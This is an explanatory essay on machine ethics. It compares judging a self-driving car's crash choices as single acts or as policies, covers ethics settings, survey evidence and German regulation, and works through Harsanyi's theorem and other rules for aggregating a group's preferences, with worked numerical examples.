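Whoever writes a program decides for all its copies at once, whereas the agents in a coordination problem decide separately. If Whiff and Poof both ran the same software, its author could have them both push. But the author is also responsible for every situation in which the program will ever run, and choices that each look best on their own may together make a bad policy.

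Most of the debate over this question concerns self-driving cars, because a carmaker has to decide in advance what thousands of cars will do when they can't avoid a crash.

### The car park

The Moral Machine, an online game built at the MIT Media Lab, shows players a self-driving car about to crash and asks which of two groups it should hit. Abby Everett Jaques argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) that this is the wrong question, because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy."

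Suppose most players would spare a baby in a stroller over an elderly person. Jaques imagines a supermarket car park in which every car follows that rule. Children can run around safely because the cars swerve away from them. Elderly people lose access to the shops because the swerving cars put them in constant danger, a result that nobody chose by sparing one baby.

People also change their behavior in response to a rule. If cars swerve onto the sidewalk to avoid people in the road, the road becomes the safer place to walk. A rule that spares everyone except jaywalkers in effect punishes jaywalking with death. The philosopher Patrick Lin gives a similar example in the collection *Autonomes Fahren* (2015). A car that must hit one of two motorcyclists would do less harm by hitting the one with a helmet, but cars programmed that way would penalize riders for wearing helmets, and some riders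 might stop wearing them.

Jaques exaggerates the danger in the car park. Cars move slowly there and can usually brake, so a rule for unavoidable crashes would rarely apply. But the rule would still put all of the extra risk, however small, on one group.

### Does the car park refute calculation?

The example refutes scoring each choice separately, but not scoring the rule as a whole, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a town has ten such crashes a year, and sparing the child each time gains 50 more years of life than sparing the elderly person. A machine that judged each crash separately would spare the child all ten times, for a total gain of 500 years. Now suppose 10,000 elderly residents start avoiding the shops as a result, and each loses welfare equal to a tenth of a year of life. That loss totals 1,000 years, so a machine that scored the rule as a whole would reject it.

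That machine would still be calculating utility. Rule utilitarians, who judge rules by the results of everyone following them, would recommend this. An act utilitarian could agree by treating the release of the software as the act, since its consequences include every later crash and everyone's reaction to the rule. The car park example is therefore an objection to calculating one case at a time, and a machine can answer it by including these wider consequences in its calculation.

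Jaques would probably not accept this defense. If only 4,000 residents stayed away, the loss would be 400 years and the rule would pass. But Jaques objects to the rule because elderly people have as much right as anyone to go to the grocery store, whatever the total. This second objection challenges utility calculation itself, but it has little to do with the difference between acts and policies, because someone who thinks age shouldn't decide who lives can make the same objection about a single crash.

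Jaques also argues that nobody can calculate a person's value to society. A kind young doctor might save the life of a man who becomes a new Hitler, and no computer could follow every such chain of causes. But if that ruled out all calculation, it would also rule out answering Jaques's own question of what kind of world a rule would create. We can predict that people will avoid a dangerous car park without knowing the distant effects of each person's life.

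For a town, the most useful part of the argument may be about which options to consider. A car about to crash can only steer or brake, but a town can add guardrails, build more crosswalks, and clear the sightlines around them so that cars rarely face the choice. A calculating machine could compare these measures too, but only if someone included them among its options.

Jaques suggests that the fairest rule for the remaining hard cases might involve chance. A machine that only adds up outcomes has no reason to toss a coin between two equally bad results, because the total is the same whether or not the victims had an equal chance.

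Some researchers still start from the single dilemma. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes a component for self-driving cars that learns to handle such dilemmas from human feedback. It compares a version that minimizes casualties with a Kantian version that may not use people as instruments, whatever the outcome. Either version could learn the car-park rule if the people giving feedback considered only one crash at a time.

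### For whom does the machine decide?

In Jaques's examples, the harm comes from many cars acting on the same streets. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma 2022) describes a conflict between single choices and policies that remains even when the machines' choices don't affect one another.

An artificial agent that can't itself bear moral responsibility acts on behalf of some person or group. Thoma calls the question of whom it acts for the moral proxy problem. It could act for a low-level agent, meaning whoever would otherwise have faced the individual choice, such as a driver. It could also act for a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator, who can control many machines at once. The machine's choice is judged as one user's single decision under a low-level framing, and as one instance of a policy that governs many machines under a high-level framing.

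Whether a machine's choice is judged as one act or as a policy for many affects how the machine should treat risk. In Thoma's first case, an automated rescue center can send a team to only one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first accident. At the second, it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and otherwise will save nobody. The expected number of lives saved at the second is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so a machine that maximizes this number will send the team there. Thoma thinks that many people would choose the first accident even after reflection, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. The machine would still choose the second accident if the chance of saving three people fell to 34 percent, because 0.34 × 3 = 1.02 is more than 1.

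In the second case, a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian stumbling at the roadside while another car with two passengers comes up in the next lane. Staying in lane carries a 0.3 percent risk of killing the pedestrian, and changing lanes carries a 0.1 percent risk of killing both passengers.

| | Risk of a fatal crash | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay in lane** | 0.3% | 1 | 0.003 |
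| **Change lanes** | 0.1% | 2 | 0.002 |

A machine that minimizes expected deaths changes lanes. Thoma expects many people to stay in lane, to rule out killing two.

Someone may prefer £100 for certain to a 50 percent chance of £300 because the first £100 matters more to them than the next £200. This usual explanation of caution doesn't apply here if all lives are equally valuable, because the third life saved then matters as much as the first. Utilities derived from a person's choices between gambles, like Ann's for coffee, could reflect that person's caution. But designers typically specify how good each outcome is and have the machine maximize the expected value of that score. Thoma points out that this makes the machine risk-neutral: it ignores how widely the possible results are spread around the average.

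A regulator who has to set one rule for 1,000 independent dispatches sees the first case differently. Always choosing the certain rescue saves exactly 1,000 people. Always gambling saves 1,500 on average, and the actual number will probably be close to that. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is 1.5 for a single gamble. It grows only with the square root of the number of independent gambles, so for 1,000 it is 1.5 × √1,000, or about 47. The cautious rule's total of 1,000 is therefore more than ten standard deviations below the gambling average. The chance that gambling would save fewer people than caution is less than one in a trillion trillion, and the cautious rule would almost certainly save hundreds fewer people.

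The same happens with the cars. Over 100,000 such encounters, always staying in lane would kill 300 people on average, and always changing lanes would kill 200. Thoma calculates that always changing lanes has only about a 0.7 percent chance of killing more than 250.

If one person refused to take the gamble once but agreed to take it a hundred times, those choices would be hard to reconcile with expected utility theory, as the economist Paul Samuelson observed about a similar bet. Thoma's example avoids this problem because the user, who faces only one dispatch, and the regulator, who faces a thousand, are different people making different choices.

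The regulator's confidence depends on how large the advantage is and whether the cases are independent. If the chance of saving three is only 34 percent, 1,000 gambles save 1,020 people on average, with a standard deviation of about 45 and roughly a one-in-three chance of saving fewer than the cautious rule would. Independence is also hard to assume for copies of one program, because they share the same mistakes. If the 50 percent reflects doubt about whether a new rescue method works at all, always gambling saves either 3,000 people or nobody, and a regulator has as much reason to be cautious as a single user.

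### Why neither framing is free of problems

Designers and regulators settle many choices at once, which is a reason to judge a machine's choice as part of a policy. Luck is another reason, since two people may use identical cars in the same way, yet only one happens to meet a stumbling pedestrian, and it seems unfair to hold that owner alone responsible. But machines designed to follow such a policy will make some choices that their users would reject even on reflection. Companies and governments will also control decisions that individuals used to make, while users remain closest to the harm and have to live with the memory.

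The low-level framing, which judges each choice separately, allows for reasonable disagreement about risk. Cars could have personal risk settings, or designers who don't know a user's attitude to risk could assume the most cautious reasonable one. But over enough cases, this approach almost certainly leads to a worse overall result, which designers would have to disregard while writing the software.

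Thoma doesn't conclude that either view is right in general. She also doubts that sharing responsibility between users and designers solves the problem, since each group could fairly object to being held responsible for choices that make sense only from the other's position.

A town makes policy for its residents, but it may also be a low-level agent, since Thoma counts local authorities that use automated health systems among them. Suppose a company sells the same flood controller to 1,000 towns. A cautious version would protect 1,000 homes in each town for certain, and a risk-neutral version would have a 50 percent chance of protecting 3,000. The company can expect the risk-neutral version to protect about 1.5 million homes instead of 1 million. But each town takes the gamble only once, and in about half of them the controller protects nothing. If the towns had agreed to share their losses,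 the gamble might suit them all, but they can only share the cost of houses this way, not the loss of lives.

### One setting for every car?

Judging a machine's choice as one act or as a policy can lead to the same conclusion when the users themselves would want a common policy. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that this is true of ethics settings, which determine how a car distributes harm in an unavoidable crash. They compared a personal setting, which each user chooses, with a mandatory one for every car.

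*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) summarizes one of their examples, in which three people travel in two cars, two in one and one in the other. Each person is equally likely to be in either car. One of the cars, chosen at random, has to determine whose occupants die. If both cars minimize harm, only the person traveling alone dies. If both protect their own occupants, the other car's occupants die, which means one or two deaths with equal probability, or 1.5 on average.

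We can extend the example to one traveler, Johanna, assuming her setting governs whichever car she is in. The table gives her chance of dying in such a crash.

| | Others minimize harm | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **Johanna minimizes harm** | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Johanna protects herself** | 1/6 | 1/2 |

For example, if only Johanna protects herself, she dies only when she is alone (a 1/3 chance) and the other car decides (a 1/2 chance), so her risk is 1/6. Protecting herself lowers her risk whatever the others do, so a free choice of settings creates a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone ends up with a 1/2 risk of dying, when the risk would be 1/3 if every car minimized harm. Gogoll and Müller conclude that even selfish travelers should want the state to require every car to minimize harm.

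Hübner and White (2018) explain in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that the dilemma also affects people with better motives. Some drivers would sacrifice themselves for a larger group, but only if others would do the same. Once they notice that drivers who choose selfish settings are taking advantage of them, they switch to selfish settings too.

The conclusion depends heavily on assuming that everyone is equally likely to be in any position. Someone who always drives alone would die in every such crash if all cars minimized harm, but in only half of them if all cars protected their occupants. That driver has a selfish reason to oppose the mandatory setting, while a pedestrian, who never controls a car, has an even stronger reason to support it.

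Hübner and White object that the same reasoning would justify the survival lottery, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Harris. Everyone gets a number, and whenever one person's organs could save two or more patients, a computer picks a healthy person to be killed for them. The lottery would raise everyone's chance of survival, yet most people find it unacceptable. If they are right, improving everyone's odds isn't enough to justify killing under a rule. Hübner and White would keep harm minimization but add constraints that protect people not involved in the impending crash, such as a bystander on the sidewalk. A state could write those constraints into a mandatory setting, so the objection counts against Gogoll and Müller's particular rule more than against having a common rule.

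### Leaving the choice to users, or to nobody

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, explore the opposite approach, in which passengers choose and manufacturers make sure that the car carries out their choice. Before a journey, the driver would set the knob to altruist, impartial, egoist or anywhere in between (Improbable Research, *The Ethical Knob*, 2017). In Gips's formula for an ethical robot, the user would choose how much weight each person's good receives.

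Supporters of personal settings often say that mandatory ones would be paternalistic. Thoma replies that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make. This seems right, and it weakens the case for personal settings, because a setting that may kill a pedestrian does not concern only the passenger.

In *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, Nyholm (2018) notes that Lin called personal settings a "terrible idea" because some people might choose them on racist grounds. Nyholm raises a possible compromise in which the law sets limits for every car but lets people be more altruistic than it requires. In the example with two cars, Johanna's altruism raises only her own risk and lowers other people's, so they have little reason to complain. The compromise is harder to defend if she has a child in the back seat, because she would be accepting extra risk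 on the child's behalf as well.

Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that personal settings would mostly be selfish, use other people merely as means, and increase deaths. Mandatory settings would minimize deaths, but in his view the state would be taking a moral decision away from individuals and sacrificing some people for others. He also objects on utilitarian grounds that people might live in fear of being in the smaller group when a car has to choose, much as patients would fear a hospital that harvested organs from its visitors. He therefore prefers cars with no rule for choosing one life over another, though he accepts that this would save fewer people than a mandatory setting.

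The predicted fear is the weakest part of this argument. People already accept some risk of dying in traffic, and a rule that lowered the risk might reassure them. Bracanović says his comparison is conceptual, not psychological, but a utilitarian objection based on fear works only if people would be afraid. A car with no setting is also difficult to build. As Hübner and White point out, a car will react in some way to an unavoidable crash, whether its designers planned the reaction or it follows from how the car drives. A designer who makes every car brake in its lane, for example, has chosen a policy, perhaps a good one, that consistently favors bystanders over people in front of the car.

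### What people approve of and what they would buy

A policy for cars can save lives only if people use the cars. In 2015, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 US participants. They published the results in 2016, and Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reproduces the paper with notes. They used "utilitarian" for cars that minimize casualties, even by sacrificing their own passengers.

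Most participants approved in principle of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians. In the first survey (182 people), 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second (451 people), average approval was only 23 percent when the sacrifice would save one pedestrian, but it rose with the number saved.

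People were less willing to buy utilitarian cars for themselves. The third survey asked 259 people to imagine riding with another person, such as a family member, and to rate how likely they were to buy different cars. On a scale up to 100, the median rating was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for a utilitarian car that would sacrifice the respondent and their relative. The fourth survey asked 267 people to divide 100 points among different programs. The program that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy.

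The last two surveys were about regulation. In the fifth (376 people), average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even when a car could save ten pedestrians. In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

Bonnefon and colleagues warned that a utilitarian regulation might increase deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 900 of a country's 1,000 yearly road deaths, and requiring them to minimize harm would save ten more people a year. If the requirement delayed their adoption by one year, it would take 90 years to make up for the 900 lives lost. A regulator who compared total deaths under each policy might then allow cars that protect their passengers, even though the same regulator would reject them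 when considering any single crash. So judging a machine's choice as a policy doesn't necessarily favor a machine that minimizes harm in each case.

The surveys are weak evidence about what people would buy. The participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and were not necessarily representative of the US population. Almost none of them had used the product they were rating. Nyholm adds that the surveys didn't ask people to justify their answers, and that no sound moral argument could conclude that everyone else's car should minimize harm while one's own protects its owner.

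Other evidence is mixed. In one poll that Bracanović cites, 64 percent of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. But in 2016, a Mercedes representative caused a public outcry when he said the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first. He later said his remarks had been taken out of context. Nyholm suspects that the critics didn't expect to own a Mercedes, which would fit the pattern in the surveys.

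In a representative German survey by Krügel, participants were willing to accept some risk themselves for the benefit of others. The survey used interactive pictures of traffic in which each maneuver divided risks among road users, whereas the 2016 surveys described deaths that were certain. The finding suggests that the conflict between what people approve of and what they would buy may be smaller in ordinary driving. It doesn't overturn the earlier results, because accepting a slightly higher risk is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting certain death, but cars distribute small risks far more often than they face a choice between certain deaths.

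### What Germany decided

Germany took up the question as a matter of policy in 2017, when an ethics commission appointed by the transport minister proposed rules for automated driving. The commission prohibited any choice between victims based on features such as age or gender, and said that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. It also prohibited offsetting one victim against another, but said that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

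The commission's members could not agree on a consistent explanation. In part of their report, they use the same kind of reasoning as Gogoll and Müller, arguing that a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in the interest of even its eventual victims, as long as nobody knows who they will be. The commission still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several.

The Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 turned some of these rules into law. It requires self-driving vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If it can't avoid endangering human life, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics. This rules out sparing children at the expense of the elderly, even if that would save more years of life.

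A 2022 decree added that a car may not give the protection of other road users lower priority than that of its own occupants. This rules out the egoist end of the ethical knob and the policy that the Mercedes representative had described. Neither the act nor the decree explicitly forbids or requires a car to kill one person to save several, so German law leaves the original trolley question open.

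## Can the good of a group be computed from its members' utilities?

A regulator who judges machines by their policies still has to score each policy for everyone it affects. The most influential argument for adding up people's utilities to get that score is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, which reaches this conclusion from assumptions that don't involve addition.

### Harsanyi's theorem

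Suppose that each member of a group has preferences between gambles that meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so that each chooses as if to maximize expected utility. Suppose that the group's own ranking of gambles, which a planner or a machine would use, meets the same conditions. Suppose finally that whenever every member is indifferent between two gambles, the group's ranking is indifferent too. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility W for any outcome x must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

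W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

Here uᵢ is the utility of member i, aᵢ is a fixed weight for that member, and b is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

The flood example, with its three districts and three plans, shows how the proof works.

1. If two gambles give North, East and South the same expected utilities, every district is indifferent between them, so the town must be too. W therefore depends only on the three districts' utilities.
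2. A coin toss between plans A and B gives North an expected utility of 8, East 4 and South 1.5, which are the averages of their utilities for the two plans. The town also maximizes expected utility, so the toss must be worth the average of W(A) and W(B). The same holds for any other gamble, so averaging the districts' utilities always averages W.
3. A function with this property can't curve. One more point for North raises W by the same amount wherever North starts, and that amount is North's weight.

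Each assumption is necessary. Without unanimous indifference, the town could spend money on preserving an old mill that no resident cares about. If the town didn't have to maximize expected utility, W could be nonlinear, for example by giving a gain more weight when it goes to someone badly off. And if the residents didn't maximize expected utility, they would have no utilities whose expected values represent their preferences.

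If the group only has to be indifferent whenever all its members are, some weights can still be negative, and a negative weight for South would count its gains as losses. The Pareto condition requires the group to prefer one option to another if everyone in it does, and stronger versions of it rule out negative weights. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* shows that no weight can be negative if the group finds an option at least as good as another whenever all its members do. All the weights are positive if the group also prefers an option whenever at least one member prefers it and no member prefers the alternative.

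Real groups will meet these conditions only roughly, but according to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), small violations of the Pareto condition still lead to a rule that is close to a weighted sum.

### The missing weights

Gips's formula for an ethical robot was also a weighted sum, and people had to choose the weights. Harsanyi's theorem supports the form of that sum, but Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that it doesn't identify the weights either. No proof from the same assumptions could, because utilities of 9, 0 and 12 represent South's preferences between gambles just as well as 3, 0 and 4 do, yet tripling South's utilities changes which plan has the highest total.

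| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original totals** | 13 | **14** | 9 |
| **South's utilities tripled** | **19** | 14 | 17 |
| **Each district scaled from 0 to 1** | **1.75** | 1.6 | 1.625 |

The districts' preferences are the same in all three rows, but any of the plans can win, depending on the weights. If North and East each keep a weight of 1, plan B wins until South's weight passes 4/3, plan A wins from there up to 5, and plan C wins above 5.

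The theorem does rule out plans that are worse for everyone than some alternative, though political disputes are rarely about such plans. Suppose a fourth plan gave the districts 7, 3 and 1. Tossing a coin between A and B would give them 8, 4 and 1.5, which is better for everyone, so no set of positive weights could favor the fourth plan.

Requiring equal weights doesn't help, because someone must first decide how large one point of utility is for each district. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same argument about a later version of the theorem, which can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utilities is already meaningful.

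### Ways of comparing people

Harsanyi thought that people compare different people's utilities all the time, as when someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert wonders which friend would enjoy it most (Harsanyi 2008, *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*). Critics such as the economist Lionel Robbins objected that nobody can look into another person's mind. Harsanyi replied that people's utilities differ because of factors such as genes, upbringing and experience. If psychological laws connect these factors to utility, a single function could give anyone's utility from their circumstances and characteristics. We know very little about that function and will often misjudge it, but a mistaken estimate can still be meaningful.

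This approach assumes there is a fact about how much each person gains, even if we can't measure it well. Harsanyi was optimistic about assessing ordinary pleasures and calamities, which would include most flood damage. He was less sure about cultural activities, such as an obscure form of abstract art whose admirers may not enjoy it as much as they claim. A district's attachment to an old burial ground would be similarly hard to assess.

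Peitler and Schlag proved that scaling each person's utilities from 0 to 1 follows from a few conditions, none of them psychological. The group must maximize expected utility, respect unanimous preferences and ignore people's names, and other options can affect a comparison only in limited ways. Depending on those limits, 0 and 1 represent a person's worst and best options either among those currently available or among all possible options.

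These versions can rank the same options differently. In an example that Peitler and Schlag take from Pearce, four children would get 1,001 toys each under one option and 1,000 under the other. A fifth child would die under the first option and be cured of a fatal illness under the second. If the menu contains only these options, scaling by the menu makes one extra toy worth a full point for each of the four, so the option in which the fifth child dies wins by 4 to 1. Scaling by all possible options avoids this, because the range for each of the four then includes dying, and one toy is a tiny part of that range.

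Scaling by the menu also lets an option nobody would choose affect the result. Suppose someone adds to the flood example a plan D that gives North and East 0 and South –12. This stretches South's range from 4 points to 16, so the differences between South's scaled scores for the other plans shrink. The scaled totals become 1.94 for A, 2.35 for B and 1.63 for C, and the town switches from A to B. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guide for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources, warns that this kind of rule is open to manipulation. Scaling by all possible options makes it harder to manipulate the result by changing the menu, but someone still has to decide what counts as possible.

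Both versions assume that the difference between the best and worst outcomes matters equally for everyone. If the worst outcome is a damp cellar for one person and drowning for another, each counts for one point, which seems wrong.

Engineers often avoid psychology by comparing physical or monetary losses. Hall and colleagues use the example of a power grid that can't accept all the solar power its customers produce. If every customer has identical panels and the same tariff, losing a unit of output plausibly harms each of them equally. This is less plausible if some customers depend on the income and the operator can't check who they are.

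Hammond treats comparisons between people as ethical judgements. In Hammond's sense, preferring healthy people to sick ones means judging how much society gains by healing the sick. This avoids the false claim that the weights come from people's choices, but someone must make a moral judgement before the machine can add up utilities.

### Do the numbers measure welfare?

The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem may not measure welfare, even within one person's life. Perhaps coffee does Ann only half as much good as tea, but her utility for it is 7 instead of 5 because she hates the risk of ending up with water.

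Amartya Sen and John Weymark therefore argued that Harsanyi had justified adding up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but not adding up welfare. Suppose that everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. One outcome gives two people 100 and 0 units of welfare, and another gives them 36 each. A traditional utilitarian would favor the first because it has more total welfare, 100 against 72. But Harsanyi's sum of utilities is higher for the second, 12 against 10.

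Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted to use the utilitarian formula without admitting it. Greaves gives a better defense in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Greaves argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" probably didn't refer to one exact scale, so there was no fact about whether coffee gave Ann five-tenths or seven-tenths of the benefit of tea. Harsanyi proposed a reasonable way to make "well-being" precise, and it had no earlier exact meaning for him to get wrong. But Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's argument supports only a weighted sum.

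If Greaves is right, the dispute is mostly about what to call the numbers. But a machine's designer still has to know which numbers to add. The theorem supports adding utilities that come from preferences between gambles. It supports adding Jeremy's scores from –2 to 2, or answers to a satisfaction survey, only if there is some reason to think they match those utilities.

### Fair chances and separate people

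If a town must flood one of two villages and flooding either would be equally bad, maximizing expected utility gives it no reason to toss a coin, as with Jaques's unavoidable crashes. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to this implication of Harsanyi's assumptions. A coin toss seems better because it gives both villages a chance of being spared, whereas simply choosing one to flood gives its residents none.

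Hammond's general defense of expected utility suggests a reply. People who reject the theory risk making plans that they later abandon, even though nothing unexpected has happened. If the coin selects the upper village, the town then faces the certain flooding of that village. If a toss was better than certainty before, it should be better again, so the town would keep tossing and never act.

Diamond's supporters can answer that the upper village has already had its chance. This answer is sensible, but it treats being flooded after a fair coin toss as a different outcome from being flooded by decree. Once the outcomes differ, a town that maximizes expected utility can prefer the coin toss. Hammond's measure of welfare is broad enough to include this difference. A machine scoring a flood would then have to account for how the town chose whom to flood, and how much that matters, as well as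 the flood's depth and damage.

John Rawls made a broader objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of people. It can make sense for one person to accept a painful operation for better health later, because the same person gets the benefit. A utilitarian applies this reasoning to a whole society, where the benefit may go to someone else. Under plan B, for example, the benefits to North and East do not compensate South.

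Defenders of the theorem can reply that it doesn't merge people into one, because it starts from their separate preferences and requires the group to respect those preferences when everyone agrees. In Harsanyi's second argument, an impartial observer chooses between societies without knowing which person they will be. An observer who has an equal chance of being each person and maximizes expected utility will favor the society with the highest average utility. Rawls used a similar thought experiment but, as Greaves notes, concluded that people in this position would choose the society whose worst-off members do best.

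Neither reply fully answers Rawls. The impartial observer treats other people's losses as risks within one person's life, which is what Rawls objects to. The theorem similarly requires the group to rank gambles as a single rational person would. Someone who shares Rawls's objection can reject that requirement, but would then need to answer Hammond's worry about plans that the group later abandons.

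### The sum, maximin and the product

Rawls's preferred principle is a version of maximin, which chooses the option that is best for whoever is worst off. Rawls later applied it to basic resources instead of utility. The mathematician John Nash proposed a third rule in 1950, for bargaining. It multiplies the bargainers' gains compared with what each would get without an agreement.

The three rules can disagree even in a small case. Suppose an upper and a lower village must agree on a schedule for a shared pump. The table shows how much each village would gain compared with having no pump.

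| | Upper | Lower | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule P** | 12 | 1 | **13** | 1 | 12 |
| **Schedule Q** | 8 | 3 | 11 | 3 | **24** |
| **Schedule R** | 4 | 4 | 8 | **4** | 16 |

P is best by sum, R by maximin, and Q by product. Multiplying the lower village's numbers by 10 doesn't change its preferences, but the sums for P, Q and R become 22, 38 and 44, so R is now best by sum. The lowest gains become 10, 8 and 4, so P is now best by maximin. The products become 120, 240 and 160, and Q is still best by product because every product grows tenfold.

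Each rule therefore requires different information. The sum requires comparisons of gains and losses, such as whether one village gains more than the other loses. Maximin requires comparisons of levels, to establish who is worse off. The product requires neither, but it needs a benchmark from which to measure gains. Hall and colleagues advise engineers to decide which comparisons they can defend and then use a rule that requires no others. If engineers can make no comparisons and have no benchmark, a result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem leaves only rules that let one person decide. If they can compare both levels and differences, they can combine the rules, for example by taking the average and subtracting a penalty for inequality.

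A machine choosing for a group should not minimize inequality alone. Hall and colleagues give an example in which one person loses 1 unit and another loses 2 under the first option, while each loses 3 under the second. The second option scores better on the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, because the losses are equal, even though both people are worse off than under the first.

On the power grid, maximizing the sum would waste as little solar power as possible, even if that meant shutting off a few customers completely. Maximin would keep the largest cut as small as possible. Maximizing the product, with a complete shutdown counted as zero, would never shut anyone off completely, because a single zero makes the product zero. These rules are simple enough for an operator to state openly, along with the comparisons they assume.

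Maximin and the product also have weaknesses. Maximin would choose schedule R over Q even if R gave the lower village only 3.01, so a gain of 0.01 for the lower village would outweigh a loss of 4 for the upper one. The product depends heavily on the benchmark. If the lower village could get 2.5 points without any agreement, its gain would fall to 0.5 under Q and 1.5 under R. The products would then be 4 and 6, so the rule would choose R instead of Q. A village therefore gets more from the agreement if it can manage well without one. That may be acceptable in a contract between companies, but it is hard to defend in a flood plan, because the poorest residents usually have the worst alternatives.

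These two rules can also explain why a coin toss might be better than a certain loss for one village. Suppose one option gives the villages 4 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 4. The lowest utility and the product are both 0 either way. A coin toss between the options gives each village an expected utility of 2, so the lowest expected utility rises to 2 and their product to 4. The designer has to choose whether to apply the rules to these expected utilities, which favors equal chances, or to the final utilities, which favors equal results. In the second case the toss has no advantage, because one village still ends up with 0.

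### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's gambles have known probabilities that everyone accepts. In real disputes, people also disagree about what will happen, which undermines even the assumption that a group should choose an option when all its members prefer it.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a small, traditional country that could build a bridge to a rich neighbor. Some of its people expect the bridge to end the old way of life, and they welcome that. The rest want to preserve it and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but for opposite reasons. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge.

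Suppose two equally large groups make opposing predictions about the bridge. With the bridge, each gains 4 if its own prediction comes true and loses 5 if the other group's does. Each group is 90 percent confident in its prediction, so its expected gain is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 5 = 3.1. But whichever prediction comes true, one group will gain 4 and the other will lose 5, so the total will fall by 1. A planner who weights the groups equally should therefore reject the bridge, whatever the planner believes about its effects, even though everyone wants it.

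Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that this conflict is hard to avoid. They considered procedures that combine the members' beliefs into a group belief, separately combine their values into group values, and then maximize expected utility. They required the procedure to adopt any belief that all members share and never to choose an option when every member thinks another is better. Under any procedure that meets these conditions, the group's beliefs must be those of one member.

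Mongin proved a related result without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately. If the members' beliefs and values differ enough, a group that maximizes expected utility and follows every unanimous preference must copy one member's beliefs or one member's values. If the group has two members who differ in both, it must copy both from the same person. If the group must also adopt any member's preference that no other member opposes, no ranking meets all these conditions.

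One solution is to follow unanimous preferences only when people also agree on the relevant probabilities and values. Mongin shows that this avoids the impossibility, but people can still share a belief that an observer could tell is wrong. Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains mostly black balls and a few white ones, without seeing each other's ball. Both say that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball and assuming that the other person's was black. An observer who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the number is even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) notes that such private information still causes trouble for the restricted rule. A machine that collects people's opinions would need to know what each opinion is based on as well as whether they match.

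*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) keeps the requirement to follow unanimous preferences but gives up the fixed weights. It considers two people who build a machine to act for both of them. They want an efficient policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other, each judged by that person's own expectations. Critch proved that such a machine must evaluate each person's interests using that person's own beliefs. It must also multiply each person's initial weight by the probability that person's beliefs gave to what the machine has since observed, so weight shifts toward the person whose beliefs better predicted those observations.

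*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the color, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

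No fixed weights produce that policy. If Alice's share of the weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always splits the cake, and outside that range it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever its color. Under Critch's rule, the weights start equal and shift to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob if the cake is red. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it is worth 20. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, their weights would never change, and the robot would follow Harsanyi's weighted sum.

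The shifts compound. Suppose North gives each spring an 80 percent chance of being wet and East gives it 40 percent. Each wet spring then doubles North's weight relative to East's. After three wet springs in a row, a flood controller that started out treating them equally would count North's interests eight times as heavily as East's, even though a flood would hurt the residents of both equally.

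Critch acknowledges that efficiency isn't enough to make a policy acceptable, since a machine that serves only Alice is also efficient. The theorem also assumes that both people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If the weights depend on the beliefs and utilities that people report, people may have reasons to misreport them.

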